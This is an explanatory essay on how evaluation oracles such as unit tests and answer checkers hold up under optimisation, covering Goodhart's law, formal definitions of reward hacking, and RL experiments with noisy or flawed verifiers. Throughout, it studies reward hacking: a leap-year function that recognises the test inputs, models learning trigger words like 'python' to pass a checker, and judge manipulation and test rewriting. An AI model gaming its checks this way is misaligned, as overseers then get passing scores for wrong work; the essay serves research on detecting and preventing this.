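# What makes an evaluation signal robust to optimisation: the quality and the availability of oracles

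## What an oracle is, and what optimisation does to it

An oracle is any procedure that takes a candidate output and returns a score or a verdict on it. Examples include test suites for computer programs, answer keys for arithmetic problems, exams for students, and click counts for headlines. An oracle that can only accept or reject is called a verifier. Some writers reserve the word "oracle" for a judge that never errs. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) insist that a verifier is a program with its own failure modes, not an oracle. The looser sense is more useful because it doesn't assume anything about how good the judge is.

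The goal behind an oracle is what the people using it want, whether or not anybody can measure it. A measure that stands in for the goal is usually called a proxy. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives some familiar examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citations for good research. Each measure is related to its goal but doesn't capture all of it.

To measure how far a cheap oracle strays from the goal, you need a trusted oracle to compare it with, one that is more accurate and usually more expensive. For a program, this might be a much longer test suite or an engineer who spends an afternoon reviewing the code. A trusted oracle can still be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to do mathematics, puts the share of wrong labels at about 20% in PRM800K, a set of human judgements on the steps of mathematical solutions,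 even though well-trained annotators labelled it carefully.

The optimiser is whatever pushes the score up. It can be an editor picking the best of several drafts, a training run that adjusts a model, or people responding to incentives. Neth imagines a university department that takes publication count as its target. At first research improves, but then time runs short and the staff flood journals with variations of the same paper.

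### Availability and quality

An oracle's availability depends on how much each verdict costs, how quickly it arrives, how many verdicts one can get, and whether a human has to be there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists domains where verdicts are plentiful, including mathematics (symbolic checkers and proof assistants), code (unit tests), factual questions (database lookups) and games (who won). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes a training run of 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, or about 5.3 million verdicts. Human marking would be impractical at this scale, since a person who spent one minute on each verdict would need some 89,000 hours, or 44 working years.

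Quality is a separate matter and has several parts. Soundness is how reliably accepted outputs meet the criterion the oracle is meant to check. Coverage is how much of the goal that criterion includes. Resistance is how accurate the verdicts remain on outputs that a person or a search has chosen to fool the oracle. Finally, the score has to remain linked to the goal among the highest-scoring outputs, and when somebody acts to raise the score instead of just observing it.

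An oracle can be strong on one of these and weak on another. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a formal proof, so its soundness is about as good as it can be. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check whether that statement captures the intended problem, which is a question of coverage.

### Three programs that pass three tests

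Suppose the task is to write a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. The rule is every fourth year, except for century years that 400 does not divide. The oracle consists of three unit tests, small checks that call the function on a fixed input and compare the result with the expected one. For 2023 the function should return False, for 2024 True, and for 2000 True. Here are three candidates (the percent sign gives the remainder after division):

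```python
# correct
def is_leap(y): return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)

# honest bug
def is_leap(y): return y % 4 == 0

# recognises the test inputs
def is_leap(y): return y in (2000, 2024)
```

All three programs pass the oracle, though an engineer reading the code could tell them apart in a few seconds. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so checking the years 2000 to 2399 tests the goal completely. The correct program gets all 400 years right. The program with the honest bug gets three wrong, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The last program gets 95 wrong because it misses every leap year except the two on its list.

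The honest bug is an accident that occurred because somebody half-remembered the leap-year rule and the tests happened not to include 2100. The last program contains no leap-year rule and is correct only for the years the oracle checks. With a different list, it would pass any fixed set of tests for any function, including functions that are very hard to write correctly.

Setting verdict against truth gives four cases.

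| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle accepts | correct acceptance | false acceptance (false positive) |
| The oracle rejects | false rejection (false negative) | correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the oracle accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. The leap-year tests give two examples of false acceptance. As an example of false rejection, Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that compares strings of characters. If the answer key has "1/2", the checker may reject "0.5" from a student or a model.

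How far to trust an acceptance depends on the share of programs that are right, as well as on these rates. Suppose an oracle rejects 10% of right programs and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 400 of 1,000 programs are right, it accepts 360 right programs and 60 wrong ones, so one in seven accepted programs is wrong. On a harder task, where only 50 of the 1,000 are right, the same error rates lead it to accept 45 right programs and 95 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong.

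It also matters what the errors depend on. Gupta and Joshi, following Egashira and colleagues, call an error random if nothing about the output predicts it beyond whether the output is right. A correct program that times out because the machine was busy is near enough an example. With random errors the average reward of a right output exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-},$$

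where $\rho^{+}$ is the false acceptance rate and $\rho^{-}$ the false rejection rate. In the example above that is 0.8 instead of 1. Noise of this kind weakens the signal, but the signal still points towards right outputs as long as the two rates add up to less than one. A systematic error depends on some feature of the output, such as its format or a keyword, and so it recurs whenever the feature does. When the error is a false acceptance, and the model can produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce it, the error is exploitable. The formula offers no comfort there, because the rate itself moves as the model changes.

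### Two ways of pushing the score up

A language model can give different outputs for the same request, so we can treat it as a probability distribution over outputs, called a policy. Best-of-N does not change the policy. It draws N candidates, scores each one with the oracle and keeps the highest scorer. If the oracle is a verifier, it can keep any one candidate that the oracle accepts.

On the harder task above, a single draw is right 5% of the time and the oracle accepts 14% of draws. With N at 32, the chance that at least one candidate passes is above 99%. The surviving candidate is right about 32% of the time, a large improvement on 5%. But anyone watching only the score sees near-total success, while the chosen program is wrong about two times in three. Raising N further does not improve this, because the share of accepted programs that are right stays at 45 in 140.

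Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the policy itself. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training language models, introduced the term. The model receives a question and writes a complete attempt, called a rollout. A checking function then assigns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero if not. Training makes rewarded attempts more likely.

How much more likely depends, in the most common version, on the rest of the group. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath*. The trainer samples several outputs for the same question and computes for each a group-relative advantage,

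$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar{r}$ the mean reward in the group and $s$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it. Take eight outputs of which three pass. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so each passing output gets +1.29 and each failing one −0.77. If the three that pass are the three leap-year programs, the cheat gets the same +1.29 as the correct function.

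Now suppose only one of the eight passes. The mean drops to 0.125, the standard deviation to 0.331, and the lone pass gets +2.65, about twice as much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, notes this bias: dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which the outputs mostly agree. On a hard question the one output that passes may well be the one that recognises the tests, and then it gets the bigger push. (If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.)

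The next group of outputs comes from the adjusted policy and contains more of whatever passed last time. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. This limits the optimisation pressure, which is how far the process moves from ordinary outputs towards high-scoring ones. The limit can be loose. For example, DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which limits the speed of the drift more than the total distance.

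DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because its researchers had found that learned reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the score rises while performance on the goal falls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* goes further, claiming that a deterministic verifier leaves no flawed reward model to hack, and that the only remaining failure mode is an output that passes without being correct. That failure mode could still be common, because replacing a learned judge with a program removes one source of exploitable errors but leaves open how many the program has.

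### Accurate as a measure, useless as a target

An oracle that works well on ordinary outputs can stop working under optimisation, because its accuracy depends on which outputs it judges, and training changes those outputs. Suppose an untrained policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 300 are right and pass the tests, 680 are wrong and fail, 19 have accidental bugs but pass, and one passes by recognising the test inputs. The tests give the correct verdict on 98% of these programs, and an engineer who checked fifty of them by hand would have about a 95% chance of never seeing the one that cheats. If training ends with a policy that writes only programs that cheat in this way, the same tests will give the wrong verdict every time.

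*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for learned judges. Early in training, a high score correlates with real quality. Strong optimisation then leads the policy to produce kinds of output that the judge's training data barely covered, and superficial features determine the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, makes the same point by saying that typical outputs are safe but that optimising hard enough produces atypical ones.

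The general observation dates back to at least 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The best-known version is hers, from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

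Neither wording gives a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four routes by which the link between measure and goal gives way:

- Regressional: the score is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also chooses lucky noise.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds, as with wind-speed readings beyond an instrument's design limit.
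- Causal: somebody intervenes, and the intervention itself breaks the link, as when a teacher changes the grades instead of teaching.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, takes advantage of the score. The stock example is the (perhaps legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

The regressional route is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is the mildest. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, a higher score still means a higher expected value of the goal, though not as high as the score suggests. Along the other routes, a higher score can come with a lower value of the goal. Selection alone is enough for the regressional and extremal routes, while the causal route requires someone to act on the system.

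*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal route with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The study set the adversarial route aside on the assumption that its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. That was fair in 2022, but Wang and colleagues now treat manipulating judges and rewriting tests as standard categories of reward hacking.

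### When a proxy counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under one reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ for what it earns under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

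$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If $J_1$ is the oracle's score and $J_2$ is the goal, the pair is hackable when switching policies can raise $J_1$ while lowering $J_2$.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house of three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preference between two cleaning plans, so it is unhackable. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two rooms cleaned.

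In the leap-year case, one policy might write the correct function 95% of the time and code that does not run the other 5%. Another might always write the list of test years. The first passes the tests 95% of the time and, on average, gives the right answer for 95% of calendar years. The second always passes the tests but gives the right answer for only 76% of years. The tests are hackable because the second policy scores higher on them despite being less accurate.

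Nearly every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the goal does or if one of the two is constant. The argument is short when policies can be mixed freely. Suppose the proxy and the goal are an unhackable pair and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both functions and some policy is worst under both. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. Under each function, every policy is exactly as good as one of these mixtures. If a policy matched different mixtures under the two functions, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one function and lose to it on the other, so the pair would be hackable. Each policy therefore matches the same mixture under both functions, and since both rank the mixtures by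 $\lambda$, they rank all policies the same way.

For a finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal, as long as the policies do not all behave alike. But a language model in training moves through a continuous space, where practically every oracle anyone would use is hackable under this definition. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy counts as hackable if a bad move exists, whether or not an optimiser would ever make it.

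*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a weaker requirement. The proxy must correlate with the goal under a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the goal than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as $J_r(\pi^{*}_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ is the true reward, $\tilde r$ the proxy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base policy.

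Whether optimising a proxy does harm can depend on the starting point, as an example of Neth's shows. The goal is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and resources limit them to combinations with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximising it drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25. If both start at 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises slightly from 4. The proxy is hackable in both cases on the definition of Skalse and colleagues, but judged against the starting point, it does harm only in the first. By the same reasoning, a department whose staff already do careful work has more to lose from a publication target than one whose staff hardly publish.

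## Soundness: wrong answers that the oracle accepts

An unsound oracle accepts some outputs that don't meet its own criterion. As with the 1,000 programs in the previous section, the harm depends on how common right outputs were among the candidates, and it can be large even when the oracle seldom errs. Suppose an oracle judges 1,000 candidates and accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If one candidate in ten is right, it accepts 100 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so about 85% of accepted answers are right. If one in a hundred is right, it accepts 10 right answers and about 20 wrong ones, and the share falls to 34%. At one in a thousand, the share is about 5%. Right candidates are rare on hard questions, which are also where people most want to run large searches.

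### Drawing more candidates

Drawing more candidates does not raise this share, as the best-of-32 example showed. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the general argument about sampling until a candidate passes. Every new candidate comes from the same policy and is checked by the same oracle, so the first to pass is a random draw from the candidates that would pass, however many failed before it.

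Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let $a$ be the probability that a candidate is right and accepted, and $s$ the probability that it is accepted at all. If the user takes a random one of the accepted candidates, the chance of ending up with a right answer after $N$ draws is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1. The factor $a/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are right, and $N$ does not appear in it. For the oracle above, with one candidate in a hundred right, the formula gives:

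| Candidates drawn | At least one is right | At least one passes | The chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 95.1% | 31.9% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 33.6% |

With up to ten draws, the oracle works about as well as a perfect one. After a thousand draws, the policy has almost certainly written at least one right answer, but the user still receives a wrong one two times out of three.

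The formula holds for one question at a time. Across a mixture of questions, more sampling lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose half the candidates are right on an easy question and one in a hundred on a hard one, with the same oracle for both. With one attempt at each, about 94% of accepted answers are right, because candidates for the hard question rarely pass. With unlimited attempts, both questions get an accepted answer, and only 66% of these are right. The user gets more right answers, but also many more wrong ones that look just as good.

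Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using its original unit tests as the oracle and a much larger test suite, HumanEval+, as the trusted oracle. They drew 200 programs per task from each model. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and a task on which nothing passed scored zero. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, meaning it was better not to use them.

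The same experiments showed that, among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. This limits how far repeated sampling can make up for lower ability. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model cannot catch up, however many samples it draws. This was true of several models that Stroebl and colleagues compared with GPT-4o, then a leading model from OpenAI.

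### Stricter marks and repeated questions

When the oracle returns a score, the user can also raise the pass mark. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out what this buys. As the pass mark moves, so do the true acceptance rate (the share of right answers accepted) and the false acceptance rate. The curve that plots the first against the second is called the ROC curve. Very strict marks correspond to the corner where both rates approach zero, and there the share of accepted answers that are right tends to

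$$\frac{m\,p}{m\,p + (1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the share of candidates that are right and $m$ is the slope of the curve at that corner. The slope measures how many times more readily a very strict mark passes a right answer than a wrong one. With $m = 50$ and $p = 0.01$ the formula gives 34% again. To reach 90% on the same question, $m$ would have to be about 890. Best-of-N with a score tends to the same limit as N grows.

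However, the slope at the strict corner does not determine the shape of the curve elsewhere. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracies are recorded up to a given budget, accuracy at larger budgets could still rise to perfect or fall to zero, depending on the oracle. Even if the curve is assumed to be concave, the eventual accuracy could be anything from the last recorded level to perfect. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, different judges gave similar accuracy at small budgets but different accuracy at larger ones.

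Asking the judge again about the same candidate helps if the judge's mistakes are independent, but often they are not. Suppose one candidate in ten is right and a model acting as judge accepts right answers on 90% of calls. Of the wrong answers, 30% are plausible enough that the judge accepts them on 80% of calls, and it never accepts the rest. After one call, about 29% of accepted answers are right. A majority vote over very many calls accepts every right answer but also every plausible wrong one, so the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 27%. Iyengar's general condition is that extra calls lower this share when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. They did not meet it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level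 science questions.

### Random errors in training

When the oracle judges each candidate once, selection gives the same result whether the 2% of wrong answers it accepts are random or systematic. The difference matters in training, where a wrong answer that passes by luck will usually fail the next time. Over many updates its reward averages 0.02, compared with 1 for a right answer, so training can drive it out. But a wrong answer that always passes gets the same reward as a right one.

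For the lucky kind, a short calculation shows what noise does to the training signal. Let $c$ be the share of right outputs in a large group, with $\rho^{+}$ and $\rho^{-}$ again the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The gap in average reward between right and wrong outputs is the $J$ of the previous section, which is also the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. The group's mean reward is

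$$(1-\rho^{-})\,c + \rho^{+}(1-c) = \rho^{+} + Jc.$$

Training favours outputs whose reward exceeds this mean. On average, a right output's reward exceeds it by $(1-\rho^{-}) - \rho^{+} - Jc = J(1-c)$, and a wrong output's reward falls short by $\rho^{+} + Jc - \rho^{+} = Jc$. With a perfect oracle, the two figures would be $1-c$ and $c$. Noise therefore only multiplies the signal by $J$, until the trainer divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards, which makes the gap between right and wrong outputs $J/\sigma$.

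Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this gap into an equation for how the probability of wrong outputs changes during training. If $J$ is positive that probability shrinks towards zero, if $J$ is zero it stays where it is, and if $J$ is negative it grows towards one. On this account noise with a positive $J$ affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. (A penalty for drifting from a reference policy changes that. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller $J$ leaves more wrong outputs at that point.)

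They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the verdicts of the unit tests at random. Before training the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs, it stood as follows:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved at first attempt |
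|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of $J$ has the effect the theory predicts. The claim about the end point is less well supported, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where those runs would have finished.

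The two rows with $J = 0.3$ have the same value for the theory's main quantity, but false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. The factor $\sigma$ may explain why. When an oracle rejects most correct programs and all wrong ones, passes are rare and each receives a large advantage. When it accepts 70% of wrong programs, most of the group passes and each pass receives a small advantage. At a success rate of 12.8%, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.56 with false rejections only and 0.68 with false acceptances only. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the values are closer, at roughly 0.75 and 0.60, because many groups contain no pass. By the same arithmetic, the order reverses once more than half of the outputs are correct, so the greater harm from false acceptances may be specific to hard problems.

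$J$ does not fully explain the effects of random noise either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that flipped the rewards of whole questions. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though $J$ is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Flipping a group or flipping an output

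Training's tolerance for noise also depends on the level at which the noise enters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for a whole group of outputs with some probability. Without noise, the model reached a validation reward of 0.890. With up to 20% noise, the reward stayed within one percentage point of that. It was about two points lower at 30% noise and substantially lower at 40%. These are averages over a few runs on 90 validation problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

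They then compared this with noise that affected single outputs or single test results, all at a rate of 10%. The Qwen model finished at 0.883 under group-level noise, 0.863 when the noise inverted all the results of individual outputs, and 0.852 when it inverted individual test results. A second model, GLM4 9B, also finished higher under group-level noise than under output-level noise. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

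The algebra gives a reason to expect noise on whole groups and noise on single outputs to have different effects. Inverting a whole group turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one, so at 10% noise the signal keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. Noise on single outputs instead changes how the outputs compare within a group. When all eight outputs on a hard question are wrong, inverting the whole group does no harm, because all eight then pass and every advantage is still zero. Inverting just one output gives that wrong answer the full +2.65 advantage of a lone pass. At a 10% rate, at least one of the eight flips in 57% of groups.

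Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, so a wrong program that passed once was no more likely than other wrong programs to pass the next time. They also trained against a real, persistent source of error by replacing the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. The smaller judge accepted more than 90% of correct programs, so false rejections were not the main problem.

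### Errors that recur

Studying the effect of recurring errors requires a task where the truth is always available and the experimenter controls the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, against a deliberately corrupted version of the checker and used the exact version to measure true performance. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four outputs per question.

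Some of the checker's errors were random, and others were systematic, triggered by something in the output. One version of the checker rejected right answers that used a common bracket for displayed formulas. Another accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and others accepted any output that contained a chosen word. The table gives the percentage of new questions that each trained model answered correctly at the first attempt. Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo 16.2%.

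| What the checker got wrong | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| accepted half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| rejected half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| rejected right answers containing the bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

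Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three patterns. The random errors and the rejection of the bracket only delayed learning. In the bracket's case, the model stopped using it and then learned arithmetic as usual. Even a checker that rejected every right answer written in English did no worse than delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo found that repetitive filler words confused the language detector. (The random errors were not free within 500 steps, as OLMo's 80.0% shows.)

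Training plateaued with the checker that accepted near misses. By about step 50, the checker was passing almost every wrong answer the model gave. When all outputs in a group pass, every advantage is zero, so learning stopped while the model's answers were only roughly right. Training also plateaued with the checker that accepted "Certainly". The model opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, since the reward gave it no reason to get better or worse at arithmetic.

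The word "python" led to collapse. The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, a context in which the word naturally occurs, rather than just inserting the word into a sound calculation. For the sum above, where the answer is 79.637, one such output gave about −33.05. The checker passed it, and training kept reinforcing this behaviour until almost no answers were right.

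The error rate at the start does not predict which of these happens. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about three points, while the "python" checker had a low false acceptance rate at first, because the untrained model seldom used the word. In a variant of the near-miss experiment, Egashira and colleagues cut the interval of accepted answers in half, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This checker made fewer errors than the original but gave worse results, apparently because it pulled the model's answers steadily in one direction.

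### What predicts plateau or collapse

The difference between "Certainly" and "python" lies in the company the words keep. Egashira and colleagues measure this by a trigger's conditional advantage. If $n$ outputs contain the trigger, and the exact checker would give them the advantages $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the conditional advantage is their average:

$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}.$$ Take a group of eight outputs, three of them right, so that a right output has an advantage of +1.29 and a wrong one −0.77. If the trigger appears in four outputs including all three right ones, its conditional advantage is +0.77. If it appears in four of which only one is right, it is −0.26.

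The other factor is how often the trigger occurs before training. Egashira and colleagues chose 51 three-word phrases that the untrained OLMo model used in 5% to 15% of its outputs, and trained a separate model with each phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the range:

| Trigger | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
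| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

"Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model trained with this trigger ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" came with wrong answers about as often but was rarer overall, and the model stopped using it while learning to add. Egashira and colleagues explain that training also rewards right answers, which mostly came without the phrase, so those rewards did not reinforce it. Triggers that accompany right answers spread even when they start out rare, and then the model reaches a plateau.

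Gupta and Joshi reduce this to a product, conditional advantage times initial frequency. The product ranks the harmful triggers correctly, at −0.017 for "reason step by" and −0.008 for "let me verify". But it would also rank "let me verify" below "add the first", which has a positive product, even though "add the first" left a worse model. The two factors are more useful separately. The sign of the conditional advantage distinguishes plateau from collapse, and the frequency matters most for whether a harmful trigger takes hold.

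A trigger must also be rewarded often enough. When the checker accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse permanently. Qwen's reward fell, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the model did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as if the checker were clean. This makes sense, because a trigger that gives an average reward of 0.5 is better than answering when the model is right 20% of the time, but worse when it is right 90% of the time. The model must also be able to find the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, never wrote "python" in these runs, so the flaw did it no harm.

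These experiments show that two oracles with the same error rate can lead to nearly opposite results, but they used only planted errors in one kind of arithmetic. Real oracles have many flaws at once, and their operators have no list of what triggers them. The experiments also don't cover people or programs that deliberately search for an input the oracle will accept.

### When the wrong share grows

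Conditional advantage describes a trigger before training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives an exact condition for whether wrong answers are becoming a larger share of what the oracle accepts at a given point in training. The derivation assumes that the oracle never rejects a right answer and treats training as a smooth climb up the average reward.

They divide outputs into right ones (G), wrong ones that the oracle accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, $\bar{s}$ is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Write $q$ for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Then $q$ grows exactly when

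$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when the change that favours right outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong outputs over right ones. The second term, which they call hack bias, is never negative. It arises because accepted wrong outputs contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share.

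For example, the smallest possible policy has three outputs, one of each type, and one adjustable number for each. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so the wrong share grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below. If the policy gives the right output 6% of the time and the accepted wrong one 4%, $q$ is 0.4, the sum is −0.2 and the wrong share shrinks. If the two percentages are swapped, the wrong share grows.

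A neural network has no separate number for each output, and its leakage can take other values. Suppose that whatever makes right programs more likely than rejected ones, such as valid syntax, also makes programs that recognise the tests more likely. If this raised the leakage to −0.3 and the bias stayed at $2q$, the wrong share would start to grow once $q$ passed 15% instead of 50%. As the wrong share grows, the bias term grows too, as long as the directions stay roughly the same.

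Right answers can become more common even as a growing share of accepted outputs is wrong. If the oracle at first accepts 10% of outputs, 40% of them wrong, and later accepts 80%, 60% of them wrong, right answers rise from 6% of all outputs to 32%. Reward hacking begins when the growth in the wrong share outweighs the gain from rising acceptance. This is a particular danger late in training, because once the oracle accepts nearly everything, any further growth in the wrong share must reduce the number of right answers. Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect this from the oracle's verdicts alone, which matters for trial runs.

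### Amplified or inherited

These results feed a dispute about whether training makes false acceptances worse or only passes on those the model started with. The case for inheritance begins with theory. Suppose training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The resulting policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

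All accepted outputs get the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the ratio of right outputs to accepted wrong ones was 6 to 4 before training, it is the same afterwards. Dorner and colleagues show that as the penalty goes to zero, the trained policy approaches the one that resampling until acceptance would give, with the same ceiling.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, list evidence that a model inherits the oracle's errors and evidence that it amplifies them. The evidence for inheritance is the tolerance of noise that Rad and Plesner and their colleagues report, and a preregistered study of leaky MBPP tests. The evidence for amplification is the collapses that Egashira and colleagues produced, and experiments in which a trace of cheating in a model's earlier training grew under reinforcement. The noise experiments seem weak evidence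 here, because a model cannot inherit or amplify errors that vary at random between verdicts.

Their own proposal is that this depends on how many questions the oracle accepts a particular wrong answer for. They trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of each one at every step. For each question, the oracle accepted the right product and one planted wrong answer. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the false acceptance rate fixed.

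Suppose the oracle accepts "37" for 7 × 8 and for no other question. Whenever the model answers 37 to another question, it gets a below-average reward, and the update makes 37 less likely. Because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, 37 also becomes less likely for 7 × 8. If the oracle accepts 37 for every question, training on any of them makes it more likely. Roughly, a wrong answer becomes more likely when the oracle accepts a larger fraction of its uses than of the model's outputs overall. That overall pass rate rises during training, so a wrong answer can become more likely early on and less likely later.

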